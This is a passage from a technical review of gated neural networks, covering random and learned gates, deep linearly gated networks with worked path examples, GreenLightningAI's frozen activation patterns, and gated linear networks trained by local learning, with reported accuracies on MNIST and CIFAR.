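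For example, Fiat and colleagues proved that a network of this kind can memorize $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions with about $n/d$ hidden units, up to constant and logarithmic factors. That is close to the minimum, because the network then has about as many weights as labels to fit. For 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, the formula gives 50 units, while the best earlier proof for ReLU networks required on the order of $n^2/d$, or 250,000. In practice, ReLU networks also need only slightly more than $n/d$ units, so the gap between these proofs doesn't mean that random gates are thousands of times more efficient.

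The network's average kernel for two inputs is their inner product times the probability that both open a random gate. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two inputs at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so by symmetry both open the gate with probability $1/2 - \theta/2\pi$. This kernel is a one-layer version of the neural path kernel, averaged over random gates, and earlier researchers had used it to analyze wide ReLU networks.

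Fiat and colleagues then compared networks with fixed gates to ReLU networks whose hidden weights stay within a small distance of their random starting values. If the layer is wide enough, the best network whose gates are fixed by those starting weights has a loss almost as low as the best of these ReLU networks, and the bound on the difference shrinks with the distance. They remarked that much of the theory of ReLU networks at the time was in a sense already about networks with fixed gates, because it assumed that the weights hardly move.

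The idea that ReLU networks owe their success mainly to their linear weights appears in another version of the work. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, the experiments in that version used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The ReLU network performed marginally better than the one with random gates, and an algorithm that randomly searched for replacement gates closed the gap. In the more cautious 2019 paper, Fiat and colleagues denied that the two kinds of network are equivalent and wrote that on some problems, using the same weights for the gate and the linear part leads training in a better direction. The advantage of copied gates over separately learned ones on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this.

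The two groups disagree more about which baseline to use than about the measurements. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training linear weights behind random gates raises this to 67%, and learning the gates as well adds another 13 points. Most of the improvement over chance therefore doesn't require learning the gates, but nearly all of the remaining gain over random gates comes from better gates.

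Random gates came close to ReLU networks on simple images with a single hidden layer, but they fell far behind in a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, a network with four hidden layers had an error rate of 4.0% with random gates, compared with 1.9% with ReLUs. The search that closed the gap in the one-layer experiments did so by choosing better gates, so its success is hard to count as evidence that gates don't matter.

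### Is almost all the information in the gates?

The claim that the gates store almost all the information is stronger than the experiment supports. The new value weights learned from the same labeled images as the original network, so they could relearn whatever was lost with the old values. Retraining the values behind random gates, which contain no information about CIFAR-10, still gives 67% accuracy. The accuracy after retraining therefore measures how much the gates help the values learn, rather than how much the gates store.

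A fair test would also include the reverse experiment, which keeps the trained values and learns new gates. If that recovered 80% too, the same reasoning would place almost all the information in the values. None of the reported experiments does this. The closest is in *Deep Gated Networks*, where Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained only the soft gates and reached 56% test accuracy. They took this and the success of copied gates as evidence that "the real lottery is in the gates". This is a new reading of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small sub-networks that train well on their own. But 56% from gates alone and 67% from values alone suggest that either part can learn a good deal without the other.

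The copied gating network also contains every weight of the trained ReLU network up to its last hidden layer. In the ReLU network, these weights determine both which gates open and the size of the signal that passes through each open gate. Freezing the copy preserves the weights and discards only their second use, which the experiment shows can be relearned easily. The experiment can't show that the network stored its knowledge in one place rather than another, because a ReLU network has only one set of weights.

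The result also varies between networks. The table gives the accuracy Lakshminarayanan and Singh reported in six settings. It also gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ReLU network that frozen learned gates closed. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.

| Network and data | Optimizer | Random gates | Frozen learned gates | ReLU network | Share of gap closed |
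|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Convolutional with global pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 97% |
| Convolutional with global pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 95% |

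"Almost all" describes the last two rows well. The learned gates closed only half the gap with SGD and no global pooling. In both networks where SGD did poorly, the gates closed more of the gap with Adam, so some of the shortfall may reflect how well the optimizer trained the new values rather than anything missing from the gates.

All of these networks were small and lacked the normalization layers and shortcut connections that were already common in image networks by 2020. The best of them reached 80% on CIFAR-10, while the maxout networks that Srivastava and colleagues examined six years earlier reached 90%. The experiments therefore support only the claim that, in some small convolutional networks, the learned gates account for nearly all of the advantage over random gates, provided that one can retrain the values on the original data. They don't show what the gates respond to. The gating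 network is itself a ReLU network, so its deeper gates have bent boundaries, a difficulty that a linear gating network avoids.

### Freezing the gates early to save time

If gates settle before the rest of a network, freezing them early could save computation. Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GLAI* with a method called GreenLightningAI. They first train a network with half the usual number of hidden units for 10% to 20% of the passes that a full network needs. Then they freeze its activation patterns and give each path its own weight, starting from the path's value in the trained network.

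In an ordinary network, paths that share a connection can't change their values independently. GreenLightningAI removes this restriction, so the rest of training only has to fit a linear model with one coefficient per path. There are too many paths to keep, so the method ranks them by the size of their value times the average size of the signal they pass, and deletes the lowest. The sum of these products over the deleted paths is an upper limit on the average change in the output. One of the half-width networks had 384 inputs, 128 hidden units and 37 outputs, and therefore 1.8 million paths. Only about 3% of them could be kept without giving the model more parameters than the full network it replaced.

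Mestre and colleagues tested GreenLightningAI on six tasks with images or text. In each, a large pretrained network, kept frozen, turned the input into a list of numbers, and a small network on top of it, the head, learned the task. On average, GreenLightningAI trained 1.92 times as fast as an ordinary head. The speedup ranged from 3.5 on a text classification task to 0.92, a slight slowdown, on a task with only a few examples per class. On a set of pet photographs, its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.1% for the ordinary head.

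These gains are hard to attribute to the gates. The ordinary heads were trained with SGD and GreenLightningAI's path weights with Adam, and the two also had different penalties on large weights. On the pet photographs, a linear head with no gates reached 90.6%, so the frozen gates contributed almost nothing there. They seem to have mattered more on the text task with the largest speedup, where the linear head reached 95.4% and GreenLightningAI 97.9%. Over all six tasks, with three runs of each, GreenLightningAI scored significantly better than the ordinary head at the 5% level ($p = 0.028$), but its advantage over the linear head narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.056$).

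The CIFAR-10 experiment with frozen gates gives a reason to doubt that early freezing would work as well throughout a network. Freezing the gates after ten of 60 passes, or 17% of training, left accuracy eight points below that of the ReLU network. Mestre and colleagues froze theirs at a similar stage and usually lost nothing, but their backbones had already learned most of the useful features. All six heads also had just one hidden layer, so each gate is open on a half-space of the backbone's output, not of the original image or text.

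## Networks whose gates are learned hyperplanes in the input

In a ReLU network, the boundaries where deeper gates switch bend in the input space because the signals that set those gates have already passed through other gates. The deep linearly gated network (DLGN) removes the ReLUs from the gating network, so every gate switches at a hyperplane in the input space. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) introduced the DLGN in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* by modifying their deep gated network, keeping its separate gating and value networks. Training moves the hyperplanes, so a DLGN can learn features, unlike a network with fixed random gates.

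Deep linearly gated networks share the abbreviation DLGN with differentiable logic gate networks, which are a different kind of model. Each unit in a differentiable logic gate network computes a logical function of two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and training chooses among the 16 possible functions. A gate in a deep linearly gated network instead passes or blocks a single signal.

### Building the network

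The gating network is a stack of linear layers. Write $\eta_\ell(x)$ for the list of pre-activations in layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ for the layer's weights and $b_\ell$ for its biases. Each layer works directly on the pre-activations of the layer before:

$$\eta_0(x) = x, \qquad \eta_\ell(x) = W_\ell\, \eta_{\ell-1}(x) + b_\ell.$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$\eta_\ell(x) = V_\ell\, x + c_\ell, \qquad V_\ell = W_\ell W_{\ell-1} \cdots W_1,$$

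where $c_\ell$ collects the biases. Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, call the entries of $V_\ell$ the effective weights. Each row of $V_\ell$, together with its entry in $c_\ell$, defines one gating hyperplane. A network with four layers of 20 units has 80 of them, and one can list them all by multiplying a few matrices.

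Take a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. (The gates come from an illustration by Banerjee and colleagues, but the value weights below are different.) The first layer's units, $a$ and $b$, have the pre-activations

$$\eta_a = -x_1 - 2x_2 + 2, \qquad \eta_b = x_1 - x_2 - 1.$$

The second layer's units, $c$ and $d$, combine these as $\eta_c = 2\eta_a + 1$ and $\eta_d = 2\eta_a - 2\eta_b$. The effective weights of the second layer are therefore

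$$V_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4 \\ -4 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and with the biases included,

$$\eta_c = -2x_1 - 4x_2 + 5, \qquad \eta_d = -4x_1 - 2x_2 + 6.$$

A gate is on when its pre-activation is zero or more, so each of the four gates is on in a half-plane of the input. If the gating network had kept its ReLUs, with the same weights, gate $c$ would always be on, because $2\,\text{ReLU}(\eta_a) + 1$ is always at least 1. Gate $d$ would be off only inside a wedge with its corner at (4/3, 1/3), so the region where it is on would not be convex.

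The value network doesn't need to see the input at all. In this example it starts from the constant vector (1, 2), with 1 going to unit $a$ and 2 to unit $b$. The matrix between its layers has the rows (3, 1) for unit $c$ and (−1, 2) for unit $d$, and the output weights are (1, 1). Multiplying the weights along each path gives four path values:

- path $ac$: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3
- path $ad$: 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1
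- path $bc$: 2 × 1 × 1 = 2
- path $bd$: 2 × 2 × 1 = 4

The output is the sum of the values of the active paths. The input affects it only by opening and closing gates.

| Input | $\eta_a$ | $\eta_b$ | $\eta_c$ | $\eta_d$ | Active paths | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | $ac$, $ad$ | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| (1.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −1.2 | $ac$, $bc$ | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | $ac$, $ad$, $bc$, $bd$ | 3 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 |

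A computer can calculate the same outputs layer by layer, without listing paths. At (1.8, 0) both first-layer gates are open, so the vector (1, 2) passes unchanged. The matrix turns it into (5, 3), gate $d$ blocks the 3, and the output is 5. Banerjee and colleagues say this calculation takes less than twice as much computation as a ReLU network with the same number of hidden units.

The output of a DLGN can jump at a hyperplane, which never happens in a ReLU network. A ReLU's gate switches where the signal it multiplies is zero, so the output doesn't jump when the gate closes. In a DLGN the gate and the signal come from different weights, so the signal can be nonzero when the gate switches. If an input near (1, −1) moves across the line where $\eta_d = 0$ while the other three gates stay open, the output drops from 8 to 5.

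Hard gates give the gating network no gradient, so training replaces each one with a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\eta})$, where $\eta$ is the gate's pre-activation. The approximation is worst for inputs close to a hyperplane. At (1.8, 0), gate $a$ has a pre-activation of only 0.2, and with $\beta = 10$ its soft value is 0.88, which lowers the output from 5 to 4.64. With $\beta = 30$ the output is 4.99. Inputs near a hyperplane also contribute most of the gradient that moves it, because for $\beta = 10$ the sigmoid's slope is 2.5 on the hyperplane but about 0.0005 where the pre-activation is 1.

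Lakshminarayanan and Singh used $\beta = 10$, and Banerjee and colleagues chose among values from 3 to 30 using held-out data. With soft gates, the output is still exactly a sum over paths, but each path is partly active everywhere. Paths are fully on or off only after one restores the hard gates, which can change some outputs.

### Why every active-path region is convex

Suppose a gate is on at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, so that $v \cdot x + c \ge 0$ and $v \cdot x' + c \ge 0$, where $v$ is the gate's row of effective weights. Any point on the line between them has the form $tx + (1-t)x'$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and its pre-activation is

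$$v \cdot \big(tx + (1-t)x'\big) + c = t\,(v \cdot x + c) + (1-t)\,(v \cdot x' + c) \ge 0.$$

Each gate is on in a half-space of the input, which is convex because it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A path through $L$ hidden layers is active where all $L$ of its gates are on, so its region is the intersection of $L$ half-spaces. Intersections of convex sets are convex, so the region is convex whatever the weights.

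The proof fails for a ReLU network because the equation above doesn't hold for its deeper pre-activations, which aren't linear functions of the input.

Some of the $L$ conditions may be redundant. In the example, gate $a$ requires $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 2$ and gate $c$ requires $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 2.5$, so $c$ is on whenever $a is. The region of path $ac$ is therefore just the half-plane of gate $a$. The other three regions are wedges. A region can also be empty, if two of its half-spaces don't overlap.

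Each path is active on a convex region, but the inputs that receive the same decision from the network need not form one. At (2.2, 0) only path $bc$ is active and the output is 2, the same as at (0, 0). At the midpoint of these two inputs, (1.1, 0), all four paths are active and the output is 8. Adding up simple regions can give a complicated function, which lets a DLGN fit data that no linear model can.

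With soft gates, the set of inputs where a path is at least 50% active, or 10%, is still convex, but its boundary is curved rather than made of flat pieces. The set is convex because the logarithm of a sigmoid is concave. The logarithm of a path's combined gate is a sum of such terms, so it is concave too.

### Variants

Papers use the name DLGN for slightly different models. In the version Lorik and colleagues start from, the value network receives the input, so each path contributes a linear function of $x$ wherever it is active. They then replace the value network's input with a vector of ones, which makes each path's contribution a constant, and use this simpler version to illustrate what the network learns. The vector (1, 2) in the example serves the same purpose, since applying a layer of weights to a vector of ones produces a constant vector.

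A second variant learns every $V_\ell$ directly instead of building it from a stack of matrices. Banerjee and colleagues call it DLGN-SF, for shallow features, and note that it can represent everything the original can. It can represent more when the layers are narrower than the input. With 784 pixels and four layers of 100 units, the original builds all 400 hyperplanes from the 100 directions in its first layer, whereas DLGN-SF can orient each hyperplane in any direction. DLGN-SF needs 313,600 gating weights, excluding biases, compared with 108,400 for the original.

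Depth in the gating network improved accuracy, even though a product of matrices is only another matrix. On CIFAR-100, *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) reports 61.5% for the stacked version of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, and 56.3% for the direct version. For ResNet-110, which has 110 layers and shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them, the figures are 62.5% and 49.8%. The earlier paper reports a similar gap and leaves the reason open. Training may play a part, because gradient descent behaves differently on a product of matrices than on a single one. The two versions may also have been unable to learn equivalent hyperplanes, because in a convolutional network a stack of layers can respond to a larger patch of the image than one layer can.

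The third variant gives every path its own free value and has no value network. This makes no difference with two hidden layers, because each path already has its own entry in the matrix between them. With four layers of 20 units, it replaces 1,240 value weights with 160,000 path values. Four layers of 100 would need 100 million, so Banerjee and colleagues kept it to three or four layers of 10 or 20 units. Its appeal is theoretical. Lorik and colleagues point out that, with fixed gates, fitting free constant path values is exactly equivalent to fitting a linear model with the overlap kernel, without assuming infinitely wide layers.

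### Constant inputs and permuted gates

Many people think a deep network builds complex features from simple ones, layer by layer. Windows on Theory's *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021) summarizes work by Olah and colleagues on an image network this way, with units in early layers resembling edge detectors and some in deeper layers resembling head detectors. If a value network worked like this, it should do badly without the image as input, or with its layers out of order.

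Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested two changes to a DLGN with four convolutional layers of 128 filters each, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. First, they gave the value network a constant 1 instead of the image, while the gating network still received the image. Second, they changed the order in which the four layers of gates were applied to the value network, trying all 24 orders and keeping each the same in training and testing. Neither change made a significant difference to accuracy.

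Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with larger networks, this time using the original deep gated network with frozen learned gates. The table lists their test accuracies.

| Network and data | ReLU network | Gates in order, image | Gates in order, constant | Gates permuted, image | Gates permuted, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
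| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

For the two small networks, the permuted figures are averages over the 23 other possible orders. The large networks have layers of different widths, so the experimenters only reversed the order within blocks of equal width. This is a mild change in VGG-16, where those blocks have two or three layers, but in ResNet-110 they have 36. Training the gates and values together, instead of freezing the gates, slightly lowered most of the accuracies, but they were again nearly the same under all four conditions.

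The worked example helps explain the result. Suppose gates $c$ and $d$ are in the first layer and $a$ and $b$ are in the second. A path still needs one gate from each pair, and the order of the gates doesn't affect whether an input is in both half-spaces, so the four path regions are the same as before. Only their values change. With the old weights, $ad$ now has the value 2 and $bc$ has −1, the reverse of before, and retraining can swap them back. In deeper networks the order also determines which paths share weights, and so which combinations of path values are possible. This could have affected the experiments, but apparently it didn't.

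Lakshminarayanan and Singh give a version of this argument for very wide networks, using the neural path kernel. This kernel has two factors, the inner product of the inputs and an overlap factor. The overlap factor is the product of the numbers of shared open gates in each layer, so it does not depend on the order of the layers. A constant input removes the inner product but leaves the gates, which still depend on the image. Lakshminarayanan and Singh extend the argument to convolutional networks with global pooling and to networks with shortcut connections. With $b$ shortcuts, the kernel is a sum over $2^b$ smaller networks, one for each choice of which blocks to skip.

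### Do layers build a hierarchy of features?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the value network learns path by path, not layer by layer. The 2022 paper adds that one shouldn't look for visually meaningful features in the value network's hidden layers. The experiments support this well for the value network. If the network does equally well with the gates in another order, its third layer can't be computing a necessary step between the second and the fourth.

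The gates could still form a hierarchy. In the experiments in the table, the experimenters permuted the gates only after a trained ReLU network had computed them with its layers in the usual order, so a fourth-layer gate that responds to heads still responds to heads when applied in the first layer. They also trained a new value network for each order. Permuting the layers of a finished network is a much harsher test, and these results don't imply that the network would still work.

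The experiment on the DLGN is better evidence, because a linear gating network can't build non-linear features out of simpler ones. A fourth-layer gate is a half-space, just like a first-layer gate. In a convolutional DLGN, deeper gates may still cover larger patches of the image, but they don't assemble curves from edges or heads from curves. A DLGN version of ResNet-110 nevertheless reaches 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a network can classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly without building features this way.

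The same network with ReLU gates, also trained from scratch, reaches 93.3%. The 5.4-point gain comes from letting the gates depend on one another non-linearly. Any hierarchy of features would have to be in that dependence, so the gain may rely on one. The hierarchical account may therefore be wrong about the values but right about part of what the gates do. Lorik and colleagues, who are more skeptical, argue that its supporters have yet to produce a single example of a network automatically finding a hierarchy known to exist in the data. They also cite a proof that gradient methods cannot learn certain multi-layer structures.

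Depth also lets these networks combine gates by multiplication. Stacking layers gives the network access to intersections of half-spaces, whereas placing the same gates side by side would only add their similarities. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared the average of 16 separate ReLU networks, each with one convolutional layer, to a VGG-16 value network with 16 layers of directly learned linear gates. The stacked network was about 10% better. The comparison is loose because they trained the two with different optimizers, but the difference is in the direction the product formula would predict.

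### The cost in accuracy

Replacing ReLU gates with half-spaces changes accuracy little in a weak network but lowers it in a strong one. With a small five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Lorik and colleagues measured 73.2% accuracy for the DLGN, 72.2% for the ReLU network and 40.8% for a purely linear network. With standard architectures, the ReLU networks were more accurate in every comparison.

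| Network | Reported by | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, DLGN | CIFAR-100, ReLU | CIFAR-100, DLGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Lorik and colleagues | 91% | 86% | 56.7% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-110 | Lorik and colleagues | 94% | 89% | 73% | 67% |
| ResNet-110 | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 94.0% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 93.6% | 87.0% | 73.4% | 61.5% |

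Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that the DLGN recovers more than 83.5% of the ReLU network's accuracy. But the drop in accuracy from 94% to 89% on CIFAR-10 nearly doubles the error rate, from 6% to 11%. In the ResNet experiments by Lorik and colleagues, both kinds of network classified every training image correctly, but the DLGN was less accurate on new images.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost on VGG-16 by using max-pooling in the gating network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighboring values. It raised accuracy to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100. On ResNet-110 the CIFAR-10 gain was smaller, and accuracy reached 89.5%. They regard max-pooling as a benign non-linearity because it selects among values without transforming them.

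Max pooling, however, destroys the property that makes a DLGN easy to describe, which is that each gate opens on a half-space of the input. For example, a gate that opens when the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is at least 1 is on at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but off at their midpoint (½, ½), so its region isn't convex and can't be a half-space. The 92.1% figure is therefore for a hybrid, and the figure for a VGG-16 with only hyperplane gates is 87.0%. Average pooling preserves the half-spaces because an average is linear.

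The accuracy gap also limits what someone can learn about ReLU networks from a DLGN. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the DLGN as a rearrangement of a ReLU network's computations, and suggest that it therefore avoids the problem of explanations that don't match the model they explain. That is true of explanations of the DLGN itself. But a trained ReLU network can't be converted into a DLGN, so the DLGN has to be trained separately, and it gives different answers from the ReLU network on some of the images.

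### Can a person read a hyperplane over pixels?

These papers mostly use "interpretable" to mean that the DLGN's mathematics is simple. Lakshminarayanan and Singh use the phrase "mathematically interpretable", and Banerjee and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as an exact breakdown of the output into a sum of simply structured components, a definition the DLGN meets. The 2022 paper also plots accuracy against interpretability, but it ranks the models by how little non-linearity they contain, with linear models at the top, and no one measured how well people understood them.

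A hyperplane over a CIFAR image has 3,072 weights, one for each color channel of each pixel, plus a threshold. Displaying the weights as an image of the same size would sometimes show what the gate detects. If the weights were positive in the top half and negative in the bottom half, for example, the gate would detect pictures that are brighter at the top. But nothing in the training encourages such weights, and a hyperplane that separates the training images well might look like noise.

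Even a clear picture of a hyperplane's weights could mislead, because parts of it may have no bearing on what the network does. Some corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, with a value of zero, so changing the weight on such a pixel does not affect the gate for any of the images. More generally, if a pattern is orthogonal to all the data, adding it to the hyperplane's weights changes the picture but not the gates.

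The number of pictures is another difficulty. Four layers of 100 units have 400 hyperplanes, and to interpret a single path, a viewer has to imagine which images satisfy four of them at once. Convolution helps a little because each filter applies the same pattern at every position, so the viewer needs to look at it only once.

Lorik and colleagues show that half-spaces can be easy to read when inputs have only two dimensions. Their data lie on a circle, so they could draw each gate as a shaded half of the plane and see which part of the circle it covered. For image data, they counted active paths instead. A direct test of whether people can read hyperplanes over pixels would be to show them one and ask them to predict which new images open its gate, but none of these papers reports such a test. Hyperplanes are probably easier to read for tables with a few named columns, where each one is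 a weighted score of quantities such as age and income, and a reader can at least tell which quantities help open the gate.

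## Networks with fixed hyperplanes and local learning

A gated linear network (GLN) also gates its signals with hyperplanes in the input space, but these are chosen at random before training and stay fixed. Veness, Lattimore and colleagues developed the design at DeepMind from PAQ, a family of data compression programs, and described it in *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017). PAQ's author, Matthew Mahoney, had used gates to save computation by using only a small part of the weights for each prediction. Veness and colleagues showed that the gates also let the network represent more functions.

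### One unit

Every unit in a GLN outputs a probability that the answer is yes, for example that an image shows a 7. Its inputs are the probabilities from the layer before. The unit converts each of these to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is zero at $p = ½$ and positive above it. It then takes a weighted sum and converts the result back to a probability:

$$p_{\text{out}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \text{logit}(p_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

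This is called geometric mixing. In *gated* geometric mixing, the unit has several weight vectors, and the input's position relative to the unit's hyperplanes selects one of them.

A unit with one hyperplane might receive the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, whose log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405. On one side of the hyperplane its weights are (1, 0.5), so the weighted sum of the log-odds is 0.847 + 0.203 = 1.05 and the output is about 0.74. On the other side its weights are (−0.5, 1), so a higher first probability lowers the output. The sum is then about −0.02 and the output about 0.50. The gate selects one of two weight vectors, and a gate that passes or blocks a signal is the special case in which one of the vectors is all zeros.

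A unit can have several hyperplanes. The unit's context is the combination of sides on which the input falls. Each context has its own weight vector, so a unit with four hyperplanes has 16 weight vectors. In *Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) draw the direction of each hyperplane uniformly at random and its offset from a normal distribution. Units in every layer apply their hyperplanes to the original input, so all the gates are half-spaces, as in a DLGN.

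### Learning from each unit's own error

Most networks compute their gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to find each weight's contribution. A GLN doesn't need this step. Every unit predicts the label, so every unit has its own loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the label is $y$ (0 or 1) and the unit's output is $p$, each weight in the selected vector changes by

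$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p - y)\,\text{logit}(p_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the example, with a label of 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the weights (1, 0.5) become about (1.022, 0.511), and the same two inputs would now give 0.745 instead of 0.741. The vector (−0.5, 1) stays as it was.

For given inputs, this loss is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The starting weights matter little, and Veness and colleagues set them all equal. With a suitable learning rate, a unit's total loss over $n$ examples exceeds that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The average excess per example therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

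This kind of learning works well in a single pass through the data. The 2017 paper used ten GLNs for MNIST, one per digit, each with layers of 1,500, 1,500 and 1 units and six hyperplanes per unit. After one pass they classified 98.1% of the test images correctly, or 98.3% if they kept learning during the test. Accuracy fell to 96.9% when the experimenters didn't straighten slanted digits first.

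### What the network is guaranteed to learn

Veness and colleagues proved that a GLN can learn essentially any function that gives the probability of a label. The basic theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the weights stay within a large enough bounded range, and that every unit learns by a method with a guarantee like the one above. The gates must also be varied enough. Half-spaces in all directions and positions satisfy this condition if the inputs don't concentrate on a set of zero volume, such as a line in a plane. Under these assumptions, the network's predictions approach the true probabilities almost everywhere as the numbers of examples and layers go to infinity. Two layers are enough if the function is continuous and the inputs are bounded, but they may have to be extremely wide and have very large weights.

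Similar theorems for ordinary networks show only that good weights exist, but this one also shows that training finds them. It gives no rate, though, so we can't use it to work out how much data or how large a network a given problem requires. Veness and colleagues point out that simpler methods, such as comparing each input to its nearest neighbors, have guarantees of the same kind.

A GLN can fail to solve a problem if its gates aren't varied enough. Suppose the input is a random point in a square centered on the origin, and the label is 1 if its two coordinates have the same sign. Each unit has one gate, which depends on the sign of either $x_1$ or $x_2$. Neither sign alone gives any information about the label, so the best prediction for a first-layer unit is ½. These predictions give the next layer no useful information, so it also settles at ½, and adding more layers doesn't help.

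Weights that solve the problem do exist. A first-layer unit could output 0.73 when $x_1$ is positive and 0.27 when it is negative, and a second-layer unit could strengthen or reverse this prediction depending on the sign of $x_2$. But the first unit's output would predict the label worse than a constant ½ does, with an average loss of 0.81 instead of 0.69, so local learning pushes it back to ½. Backpropagation could preserve this output because it adjusts each unit according to its effect on the final answer. More varied gates also help. If the square runs from −1 to 1, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ cuts off a corner where the label is always 1, so a single unit gated by this line can learn to predict the label there.

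A unit in a GLN therefore can't learn an intermediate feature that is useful only to later units. The 2019 paper describes the design as giving up learned features in exchange for fast learning from a stream of examples.

### One linear map for each input

Each unit converts its result to a probability, and the next layer immediately converts it back to log-odds. The two operations cancel, so the output of a network with $L$ layers is

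$$p_L(x) = \sigma\big(W_L(x) \cdots W_1(x)\; \text{logit}(p_0)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the list of input features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each row of $W_\ell(x)$ is the weight vector selected for one unit in layer $\ell$. For a fixed input, the product of the matrices is a single linear map.

For example, suppose two first-layer units both receive the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and the input selects the weights (1, 0.5) for one unit and (−0.5, 1) for the other. An output unit combines them with weights (2, 1), so the whole network has the weights 2 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, 2). The log-odds of 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.847 and 0.405, so the output's log-odds are 1.5 × 0.847 + 2 × 0.405 ≈ 2.08, which gives a probability of 0.89. An input in different contexts would select different weights, and this selection is the network's only source of non-linearity. Each unit also receives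 a constant input, which adds a constant to the map. The published algorithm clips probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, so the cancellation is exact only when no clipping occurs.

Veness and colleagues trained one GLN per digit on a single pass through MNIST, each with layers of 50, 25 and 1 units and four hyperplanes per unit. For any image, the selected matrices multiply out to 784 weights, one per pixel. When they displayed these weights as pictures, the shape of the digit was visible. They argue that such pictures can reassure users that a model predicts well for the right reasons, and that GLNs don't need the gradient-based methods used to explain other networks.

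The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because in a ReLU network the gradient with respect to the input also gives the exact weights of the linear function that applies to that input. The paper doesn't compare its pictures with the weights of a plain linear classifier, so it isn't clear how much of the visible digit shape depends on the gates.

### Keeping earlier tasks

A network that learns one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Veness and colleagues tested GLNs on a sequence of eight tasks made from MNIST. They made each task by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same random order, with a different order for each task. After training on each task, they measured accuracy on all the tasks so far. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

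One experiment compared ten GLNs, each with layers of 100, 25 and 1 units and six hyperplanes per unit, to a ReLU network with layers of 1,000, 250 and 10 units. It also included a version of the ReLU network trained with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Unlike a GLN, this method must be told when a new task begins. With one pass per task, the GLNs learned new tasks and retained old ones better than either version of the ReLU network. Elastic weight consolidation did better than the GLNs only when it had ten passes per task.

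The random hyperplanes explain much of this result. Two inputs select the same weight vector in a unit with six hyperplanes only if they fall on the same side of all six. If the hyperplanes pass through the origin, this happens in about 33% of units for inputs 30 degrees apart, but in only 1.6% for inputs 90 degrees apart. If the images in a new task are very different from the old ones, training mostly changes weights that the old images don't use.

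The GLNs' larger size may also have helped. The two designs had the same number of units, but each GLN unit stored 64 weight vectors. Calculated from the layer sizes, the totals were about 52 million weights for the GLNs and about one million for the ReLU network, so the GLNs had much more room to store new tasks separately.

### Predicting numbers

Budden, Marblestone and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks*, adapted the design to regression, where the answer is a number. Each unit outputs a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and combines the distributions it receives with non-negative weights:

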